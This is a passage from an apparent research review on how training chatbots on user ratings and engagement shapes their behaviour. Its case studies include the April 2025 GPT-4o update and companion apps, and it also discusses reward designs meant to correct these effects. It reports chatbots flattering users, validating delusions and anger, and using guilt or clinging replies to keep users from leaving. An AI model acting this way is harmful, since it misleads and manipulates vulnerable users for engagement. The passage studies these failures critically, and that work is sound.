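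The reward model also pushed towards longer texts, so the engineers added a penalty on length. When they trained for too long, its scores kept rising while the texts became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues therefore stopped training early, relying on a second reward model and a small number of human judgements. They measured clicks but not which kinds of wording became more common, so the experiment can't show whether people clicked on ads that were more emotional, more novel or clearer.

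### Changes in the characters' answers

Nie and colleagues recorded how their chatbot's answers changed across versions, though they did not track every feature through the final version. They used a language model to assess tone and simple counts for emojis and length.

| Measure | First version measured | Version 7, the last before launch | Last version measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with positive sentiment | 47.3% (version 1) | 55.6% | 63.0% (version 8) |
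| Answers that do not preach | 76.3% (version 4) | 90.9% | 94.9% (version 11) |
| Answers with an emoji | 27.8% (version 1) | 26.1% | 16.7% (version 12) |
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 51.9 (version 1) | 58.9 | 44.8 (version 15) |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 35.4% (version 2) | 50.5% | 58.7% (version 14) |

Much of the change in tone happened before the public launch, when the team relied mainly on annotators and internal testers. The share of preachy answers, measured separately and only during this period, fell from 26.9% in version 3 to 18.6% in version 6. These changes therefore reflect what annotators and engineers wanted more than what the public rewarded.

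The published figures for emojis conflict. According to the main text, emoji use rose by 238.5%, with spikes in versions 11 and 12, and the team later corrected it. The full list of results shows a fall, with emojis in 15.9% of version 11's answers and 16.7% of version 12's. The two sets may come from different prompts, but they don't support a simple claim that selecting for engagement fills answers with emojis.

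In a small but more informative experiment, the engineers deleted all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so that it could not reward emojis directly. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and began to clean up the training prompts as well. Another explanation is that emojis appear in the same answers as other features the reward model scored highly, such as playful wording. Emojis could then become more common without being rewarded themselves, like the compliments that accompany working code. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but both imply that hiding a feature from the reward model does not always stop it from spreading.

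MATH scores fell from 68.0% for the Llama model that the team started with to 35.4% for version 2, long before the launch, and later versions recovered part of the loss. This pattern doesn't show a steady loss of ability from selecting for engagement. Scores on a set of short programming tasks, by contrast, fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14. Both declines may simply reflect how much mathematics and code the engineers included in each round of training.

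### Comparing the results with the predictions

Meta AI's brighter tone fits the prediction that warmth earns more approval than anger. It is the best evidence so far that live ratings favour a warm style, because the three versions differed only in the weight given to heart reactions. But the experiment did not test warmth against anger, since a well-behaved assistant hardly ever writes an angry answer and training had almost none to select. The result also doesn't fully rule out the arousal account, because a cheerful answer full of exclamation marks may be as high in arousal as an angry one.

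The share of the chatbot's answers that did not preach rose before the launch and again between versions 8 and 11. This counts against applying the research on sharing directly to chatbots. If moral language attracted approval in a chat as it seems to attract retweets, a chatbot selected for being engaging should have become more moralising. The decline in preaching fits the prediction that moral language lowers approval when it is aimed at the user, as a chatbot's lecture is.

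However, Nie and colleagues treated preaching as a fault and watched for it, so they may have removed it regardless of what users thought. They also did not count how often the characters condemned other people on the user's behalf. If that became more common while the lectures disappeared, the characters would have used moral language as often as before but directed it at other people instead of the user, as the prediction implies.

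Han and colleagues' results support one half of the prediction that ratings and engagement signals favor different endings to a conversation. Training on hearts produced more goodbyes and fewer questions, as one would expect from a signal that users often give as they leave. But they did not report whether conversations became shorter or whether fewer people came back. The character chatbots provide some evidence against the prediction, because the model that predicted thumbs-ups and the model that predicted further messages both agreed closely with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. However, neither team varied the endings separately, and signals that agree about whole versions could still differ on a closing question.

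Neither team measured how often its chatbot agreed with mistaken users, so the experiments don't test the prediction that agreement earns more approval than novelty.

Neither team measured accuracy in live use. Nie and colleagues used standard tests such as MATH, which are unlike most conversations with a fictional character. Han and colleagues read messages that had received hearts and found that some were factual answers users seemed to think were correct. But the reward model trained on those hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and the team considered it useful only for improving tone and style.

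This could be because users reward accuracy only where they can check it. But the reward model was also small, with 8 billion parameters, and may have lacked the knowledge to recognise errors that users had noticed. Only directly comparing the hearts that users give to true and false answers could distinguish between the two explanations.

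## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and other records from deployed chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days. It is the best-known case outside Meta of a chatbot becoming too agreeable after training on ratings. OpenAI published two explanations but hardly any numbers. Records from Claude and several companion apps contain more data, but they don't establish cause and effect either.

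### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the effect of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

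An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose that the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and that each of two new rewards scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. Each new reward takes a fifth of the total weight from the primary one. The frank answer's lead is then

- no new reward: 0.5
- one new reward: 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
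- both new rewards: 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1.

Training with either new reward alone would still favour frankness, but training with both would favour flattery. OpenAI did not publish its reward weights, and some of the real changes were not rewards, so the actual mechanism may have been different.

It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of ratings was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two explanations, says it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. The second describes the reward based on those ratings as an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings in another way, such as selecting answers for the model to imitate. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings as a reward for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years.

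### Known and suspected causes

OpenAI established that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic and that its training included the new reward. It was much less certain about the cause, writing that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so generally.

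Measuring the effect of the ratings would require comparing the updated model with one trained identically except for the new reward. OpenAI has not reported such an experiment. Meta's heart experiment varied only the weight on predicted hearts, so it is better evidence of what ratings do to a model, although the changes were milder.

The new reward probably wasn't the only cause of the sycophancy. The March version that OpenAI restored also had problems with it, according to *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation.

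OpenAI reported that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Anger is a high-arousal emotion, so this could mean that users reward answers that stir up strong emotions. But agreement alone would also explain the behaviour, because a model that goes along with whatever users feel will echo their anger and doubts. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the model also stirred up calm users, but OpenAI published neither conversations nor counts.

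### Why testing did not stop the release

The update's results generally looked good in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI followed the test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

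The A/B tests were a weak check on the new reward because they also relied partly on thumbs ratings. If training on thumbs ratings makes a model more flattering and users like flattery, the new version should also get better ratings in the test, even if its answers are no better for users.

Later reporting suggests that usage played a larger role. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, OpenAI tested several versions and chose one labelled "HH" because its users returned more often. The Decoder also reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. If so, OpenAI selected for approval during training and for return visits when it chose which version to release. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received an endorsing reply also said they were more likely to return, so both steps may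 have favoured agreement.

The two accounts agree that OpenAI released the update despite a warning, but they conflict about how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it.

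After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. These changes reduce the influence of A/B tests on release decisions, but they don't by themselves change what the model learns from ratings.

### Heavy use and harm

The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update was fully available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases by itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders received many strange e-mails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever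 had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them.

Journalists find such cases because something went wrong, so the cases can't show how common the harm is or how many people would have had a crisis anyway. But the e-mails illustrate a problem with treating praise as a sign of quality, since people who were losing touch with reality wrote to thank the company.

A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also casts doubt on usage as a measure of success. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that measures success by usage gives the most weight to the users who are, on average, doing worst.

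The study led safety researchers at OpenAI to suggest reminding users to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea was dropped for months, and that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough.

### User signals after the rollback

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to change how it used feedback and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But usage remained a priority. The Decoder reports that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI brought back a warmer tone after users missed GPT-4o's friendly manner.

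In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. By their account, an earlier shift towards such feedback had significantly raised daily active users, and Altman believed the company had dealt with the shift's worst effects. They don't give the size of the increase or say how OpenAI separated the shift's effect from those of other product changes.

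The next public account came in January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o. According to Fortune (2026), the company wrote in a blog post that it had developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Users of the newer models can choose a friendly style and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. In the statement as Fortune reports it, OpenAI describes the personalities it offers but does not say whether it still uses thumbs ratings as a reward in training.

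At least a small group of users wanted warmth, and begged Altman to keep GPT-4o. But these were the people most attached to the old model, and users who had found it tiresome had no reason to campaign. Letting people choose a style reduces the need to impose one group's taste on everyone, though a user who asks for warmth may still get more agreement with it, because training tends to produce the two together.

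### How Claude's users rated conversations that could harm them

Unlike OpenAI's statements, Anthropic's records show how often a problem occurs and how users rated the conversations where it did. *Who's in Charge?* describes a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers call a conversation disempowering if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, replaces the user's own value judgements, or leads the user to act against their own values. They usually couldn't see what people did afterwards, so they mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

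A small model first removed conversations where disempowerment was unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of disempowerment. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "mild" counts as a match even if a person would have chosen "moderate".

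To study approval, the researchers applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The table combines the two samples. The ratings columns compare the share of thumbs ratings that were positive with the average for rated conversations.

| What the conversation could distort | Most common form | Severe cases | Ratings where the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where it seems to have happened |
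|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Sycophantic validation | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Verdicts on someone's character | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Complete scripts for the user to follow | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which it could seriously distort a user's beliefs. Moderate and severe cases are concentrated in personal subjects, making up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software.

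The last column partly reflects how the researchers identified these cases. They looked for signs such as users regretting that they had sent a message Claude wrote, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Users who had adopted a false belief usually went on believing it and rated the conversation favorably. This fits the prediction that ratings reward accuracy only where users can check it. A user may learn from later events that a message to a former partner was a mistake, but someone who believes they are under secret surveillance can explain away any evidence against it.

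Conversations that could distort value judgements also got above-average ratings. In many of them, Claude called people in the user's life "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive", so the ratings are consistent with the prediction that moral language helps when it sides with the user. However, the category also includes verdicts on the user's own behaviour, and the researchers did not report separate ratings for the two.

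### Why a comparison group matters

Higher ratings for these conversations don't prove that users preferred the disempowering answers, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations come from people who want reassurance and give a thumbs-up 90% of the time, and another 9,000 come from people who give one 70% of the time. Both groups rate this way whatever Claude writes. If Claude validates a doubtful belief in 500 conversations from the first group and 100 from the second, the validating conversations get 87% thumbs-up and the others 71%, even though validation didn't change any ratings.

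The researchers found the same pattern within every subject area, so harsher ratings for software help don't fully explain it. But people who ask about the same subject, such as their marriages, can still differ in how easily they are pleased. Users also rated whole conversations, which makes it harder to tell what they were reacting to.

Even if the association is not causal, it can matter to a company that trains on such records. A reward model could learn to favour validation, as Meta's heart model learned to favour "bye", and training could then make the chatbot validate users who never wanted it. Observational records can therefore reveal a risk in the training data before anyone trains on it, but measuring what users prefer requires giving similar users different answers.

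The researchers came closer to such a comparison by testing a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They created 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each and applied best-of-N sampling with the reward model. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the reward model neither favored them, as the people who left ratings apparently did, nor selected against them. The model that graded the answers sometimes graded nearly identical ones differently, which could have hidden a small effect.

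The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Newer models may have behaved worse, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models also give users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that sycophancy has been declining across its models, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to the models alone.

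### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, so they benefit when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified 200 replies from each app.

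Emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something, appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. It appeared in none of the replies on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness.

These figures don't show that training on engagement produced the pressure. Companies may have written clingy characters on purpose, or the models may have learned such lines from romantic fiction. The difference between Flourish and the others suggests that a company's aims matter, but Flourish is only one app.

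De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effect with a comparison group. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 people said goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply, then could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
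|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Asks why the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five kinds of pressure kept people writing. But in about 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, people repeated their wish to leave. Replies such as "You can't stop me" would still count as engagement for a company that measured it by the number of further messages.

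The additional messages were associated with curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Curiosity mattered most after the hint at one more thing. Angrier people wrote more but did not stay longer, apparently because they objected briefly and left. This is some of the first evidence that arousal affects engagement with a chatbot, and it suggests that an engagement signal can reward answers that annoy people. The researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings, so the link between anger and writing is less certain than the effect of the replies. Participants also said goodbye because they had been told to, so some may not have wanted to leave.

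The results partly support the prediction that, at the end of a conversation, replies that increase engagement will lower satisfaction. Begging and physical restraint increased both the number of messages and the stated intention to quit. Hinting at one more thing increased messages the most but did not measurably affect the intention to quit. Contrary to the prediction, it also left enjoyment unchanged in a further experiment with 1,160 people. A company could therefore select for such hints without seeing satisfaction fall, although these experiments did not measure thumbs-up ratings or whether people came back the next day.

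### Longer chats and returning users on Chai

Chai had the lowest rate of emotional pressure of the five, yet two years earlier its developers had published a method for selecting replies by engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on novels. The model generated four replies to each message, and a small reward model chose which one to show. This was best-of-N sampling during the conversation, and the chatbot was not trained on the chosen replies.

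The researchers compared three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. They tested each model on a different group of new users for 30 days. The table shows the change compared with using no reward model.

| Reaction predicted | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
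|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting for continued conversation made chats longest but retained the fewest additional users. Avoiding replies that users rejected hardly lengthened chats but improved retention about twice as much. The margins of error for these two retention figures (about 4.5 points each way) do not overlap. Rejections were therefore a more useful signal than continued conversation for a company that wants people to come back. The advantage of combining both signals over using rejections alone is less certain.

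Star ratings were also more useful for identifying bad replies than good ones. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84% of the replies they rated, so the few low ratings carried most of the information. A reward model that predicted four stars had no measurable effect on conversation length, while one that predicted at least three stars increased it by about 10%.

The manuscript is unfinished in places, with an "X" in place of some results, and the chatbot was far weaker than current ones. Irvine and colleagues also did not examine the wording of the winning replies. Users may have stayed for flattery or suspense, or the reward model may mostly have removed replies that made no sense.

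## Reward designs that could correct the signal

Live feedback arrives early, comes from few people and often rewards agreement. Engineers can try to correct these faults by changing when users rate an answer, how much each rating counts, or what an answer has to achieve besides good ratings. Researchers have tested most of these corrections in simulations or small experiments, and seldom on a live chatbot.

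### Rating an answer after its outcome

A shopper who rates a chatbot right after the conversation is partly rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out. If the chatbot says that a television has 8K resolution, the shopper expects to enjoy it and rates the advice highly, whether or not the claim is true. Training can therefore raise ratings by improving the advice or by making users too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues propose in *RLHS* (2025) that raters see the outcome before they rate the advice.

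Real outcomes can take weeks to appear, and it would be unethical to let people act on bad advice just to collect better ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate what happens next. In the simulation, the user buys a product or declines, learns whether it has the feature they needed, and only then rates the chatbot. The simulated product doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about it, so exaggeration can't improve the outcome the rater sees. The simulation may still be wrong about the world, but the chatbot can't influence those mistakes.

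In the main test, the chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, but the shopper could not. A larger model played the shopper and chose the better of two conversations, either immediately or after learning the outcome. The researchers also scored the shopper's actual outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored the lowest price among products that had it, divided by the price paid. As training on immediate judgments went on, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero, so shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. Satisfaction and the score both rose when the chatbot was trained on judgments made after the shopper learned the outcome.

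Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, one trained each way.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the shopper did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, judged by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

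The two groups were about equally pleased until they learned what they had bought. With roughly 100 people per chatbot, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.05 points. An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have given no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

Shopping suits this method unusually well, because features such as a television's resolution are matters of fact. For advice about a quarrel, the simulator would have to predict how the other person reacts and how the user feels months later. A simulator that shares the chatbot's tendency to side with the user might predict a good outcome. On a separate benchmark, hindsight training reduced the sycophancy rate only from 68.5% to 66.7%. In the experiment, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't use their second ratings to penalise a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

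Some products provide real outcomes quickly enough that they don't need a simulator. The code completion tool that Dong and colleagues describe learns from the code programmers finally keep, which it collects once they move elsewhere or change the surrounding lines. This works because programmers are responsible for code that has to run. A general chatbot could ask users a week later whether its advice had helped, but fewer would reply. Asking later also does little to reveal false beliefs that users still hold, and in the Claude records such users still rated their conversations favourably.

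### Weighting the few who rate

Suppose programmers rate 1% of a chatbot's answers, while people who chat for companionship rate 10%. Inverse propensity weighting divides each rating by the probability that it was given, so a programmer's rating counts as 100 and a companion user's as 10. Each group then counts in proportion to the number of answers it receives. The method assumes that, within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate.

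Weighting ratings by the inverse of each user group's response rate fails when satisfaction itself affects who rates. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 users in a group are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the company gets 16 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, so 44% are positive. The company can see only the group's overall response rate of 3.6%, so it gives every rating the same weight, 1/0.036 or about 28. The weighted share is still 44%, although 80% of the users are satisfied.

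The correct weights would be 50 for a positive rating and 10 for a negative one, so that the 16 positive ratings represent 800 satisfied users and the 20 negative ratings represent 200 dissatisfied ones. But to calculate these weights, the company would have to know how many silent users were satisfied, which is what it set out to estimate.

Morandi and Viswanathan measured this failure in their simulation, in which 62.5% of answers were good. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was from that figure. The last column is their own method, which adds rough assumptions about how readily users press each button.

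| How much likelier dissatisfied users were to rate | Raw ratings | Weighted by 1/P | With assumptions about response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Up to 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting removed almost all of the error when only the topic affected who rated, and about a third or less in the other cases. The added assumptions helped when they were roughly right, but they caused the error in the first row because they are based on unhappy users being more likely to respond. That may not be true of every product. For example, about three quarters of the ratings on Claude were positive.

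Weighting also makes estimates noisier. If only one answer in a thousand gets a rating in some group, each rating counts as 1,000, even if it was a misclick. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, mentions capping large weights as one response but adds that finding the right weights remains a major challenge.

The method in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* estimates two probabilities for every answer, that the user approves and that the user acts. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.1. If the answer got no reaction, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

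(0.6 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.57.

Ordinary training would count this answer as a failure, while the new method counts it as 57% liked. The researchers tested the method on three public datasets with known labels, simulating which users would react. The new reward model explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% when silence was treated as dislike, and 6%, 15% and 59% with plain propensity weighting.

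The proof that the new method is unbiased assumes that the method estimates the probabilities correctly. Reactions alone can't guarantee this, because an approval probability of 0.6 and an action probability of 0.1 produce as many reactions as probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. A company can learn more by choosing at random which users to ask. It then knows the probability of asking each user, but it still has to account for those who don't answer.

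### Taking the user's opinion out of the score

To find out how much a reward model values agreement, engineers can keep the answer and change the user's opinion. Suppose a glowing review of a poem scores 0.8 when the user says they love the poem and 0.5 when they say they dislike it. Neither the poem nor the review has changed, so 0.3 of the score is a premium for agreement. A corrected reward could be

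r(x, y) − k × max(0, r(x, y) − r(x′, y)),

where x is the original prompt, x′ is the same prompt with the opinion removed or reversed, and k sets the strength of the penalty. With k = 1, the review scores 0.5 in both cases.

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty from a different requirement, that training must not make a chatbot agree with mistaken users more often than it did at the start. They subtract a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees with a mistaken user. With β as the strength of the drift penalty, the smallest sufficient amount is

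λ = β log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if this is negative. Here m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over correcting ones. If agreeing answers all earn 0.03 and correcting ones 0.02, as in the earlier example with thumbs-ups, λ is 0.01 and agreement stays at 30%.

That leaves the original 30% in place. The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement and a way to tell when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty. They warn that users often imply a view without stating it, and that a chatbot in training could exploit the detector's mistakes.

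Other researchers have compared the chatbot's answers instead of the reward model's scores. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a basic test that keeps the task fixed, varies the user's stated preference and measures how far the answer moves towards it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of comparison for training. The model answers a question without the user's opinion, then learns to give the same answer when the prompt begins with something like "I like answer A". This made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models less sycophantic, with no loss on a general knowledge test.

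*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) bases a reward on a model's two answers to the same question, one given without pressure and one given after a user has claimed authority and asserted an opinion. A second model estimates the probability that the two answers contradict each other, and the reward falls as that probability rises. Every question comes with two opposing sets of evidence, so the model can't score well by ignoring the evidence and always giving the same answer. Further terms reward it for following the evidence and penalise hedging.

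The sycophancy rate fell by about 16 or 17 percentage points in all five models tested on a benchmark with a simpler kind of pressure, in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 it fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, but every model still gave way more than half the time. When Mohsin and colleagues left out the term for resisting pressure, answers drifted about five times as far when pressure increased, while most other measures barely changed. The improvement therefore depended on that term, not just on more training.

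The training did not reduce moral sycophancy or the tendency to accept a user's framing of a problem. Both are closer to the personal disputes in which people rated endorsement higher, so the method worked less well where live feedback is probably most harmful.

### When the user is right

Users' opinions are often correct, so a chatbot does not become better informed by ignoring them all. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four versions of the consistency method, then tested them on questions they got wrong unaided, adding a hint that named either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the drop was about as large for correct hints as for wrong ones.

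This follows from the objective, since a model can fully satisfy it by ignoring every hint. The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. All the training hints came before the question. With one method, Llama's tendency to follow wrong hints fell by 82% when the hint came before the answer options, but by only 17% when an equally persuasive hint came after them. A company that tested only wrong hints in the usual place would miss both problems.

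Other anti-sycophancy methods have the same side effect. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of correct suggestions from users, compared with 65% to 80% for models trained with the paper's own reinforcement learning method. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) suggests that the trade-off arises because giving in to pressure and responding to evidence rely on overlapping parts of the model. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that sycophancy and useful updating tend to rise and fall together across models.

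The trade-off may depend partly on how much the model can write. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), sycophancy and self-correction look like a single tendency when a model has to stop before it finishes reasoning. With enough room, the two can be told apart, and users' objections lead to more corrections than mistakes. Gupta and colleagues had their models answer with a single letter, which left no room for reasoning. Their result still supports testing any penalty on cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong.

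What engineers remove from the prompt also matters. A user who explains how two drugs interact is giving evidence, while one who says "as a doctor, I expect you to agree" is applying pressure. Mohsin and colleagues tried to penalise only yielding to pressure. This is difficult in ordinary conversation because evidence and pressure often come in the same sentence. Preferences make it harder still, since a user who says they hate coriander should get a different recipe.

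### Surveys and approval across a divide

A company can also ask users for a considered judgement instead of inferring one from their clicks. In the experiment by Milli and colleagues, ranking tweets by what users said they wanted made the feed less angry. They also cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven content platforms agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in ranking, and that this can improve user retention. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a consensus among insiders and includes no figures.

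For a chatbot, the survey could go to a random sample of users the next day and ask whether an answer had helped them decide or do something. Survey answers are far scarcer than clicks, so a model trained to predict them has less data. A survey also corrects for impulsive reactions better than for mistaken trust, so it may not remove the preference for agreement. People in the experiments on personal disputes described sycophantic replies as objective and fair, and they would presumably say the same in a survey.

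Bridging deals with a different weakness of approval, that people like what favours their own side. It rewards content approved by people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write notes that add context to posts, and a note becomes public only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. A simple version predicts each rating as

average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's position × note's position).

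The formula's last term captures approval that comes from being on the same side, and the system ranks notes by the quality term. Suppose three quarters of the raters belong to one camp, at position +1, and the rest to another, at −1. Answer A pleases 90% of the larger camp and 20% of the smaller one, while answer B pleases 60% of each. A has the higher average approval, at 72.5% to B's 60%. The formula splits A's approval into 55%, which doesn't depend on the camp, and 35 points that are added for the larger camp and subtracted for the smaller one. B's approval is the same in both camps, so B ranks higher, by 60% to 55%. In this example, the formula gives both camps equal weight however many raters each has.

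When someone asks a political question in a private chat, only that person sees the answer, so nobody from the other political camp can rate it. A company could train a separate reward model on each camp's ratings of answers to similar questions, then use the lower of the two predicted ratings as the reward. It could also show answers to a panel of people with different views, but only with the user's consent, and the panel would not know the user's circumstances.

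When a user describes a quarrel, a bridging reward could favour replies that both the user and the other person would accept as a fair account. A company could also submit the same quarrel from each side and check whether the chatbot reaches compatible verdicts. Models often fail this test. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark in which, in 48% of cases, 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

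Bridging, which rewards answers that people who usually disagree both rate highly, can reduce partisanship but can't establish accuracy. Many questions, such as what to do about a rash, don't divide people into opposing groups. People who disagree about politics can also share a misconception about antibiotics, and a vague answer may offend neither side.

### A floor under accuracy

Most reward designs add scores together, which allows a pleasant tone to compensate for errors. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for liking and 0.6 for accuracy, while answer B scores 0.5 and 0.8. Accuracy has a weight of 0.7. The totals are then

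- liking weight 0.3: A = 0.69, B = 0.71
- liking weight 0.5: A = 0.87, B = 0.81.

The winner switches between A and B at a liking weight of 0.35, even though the answers themselves stay the same, and the engineers may have chosen the weight for unrelated reasons. An accuracy floor of 0.75 excludes A, so B wins at any liking weight.

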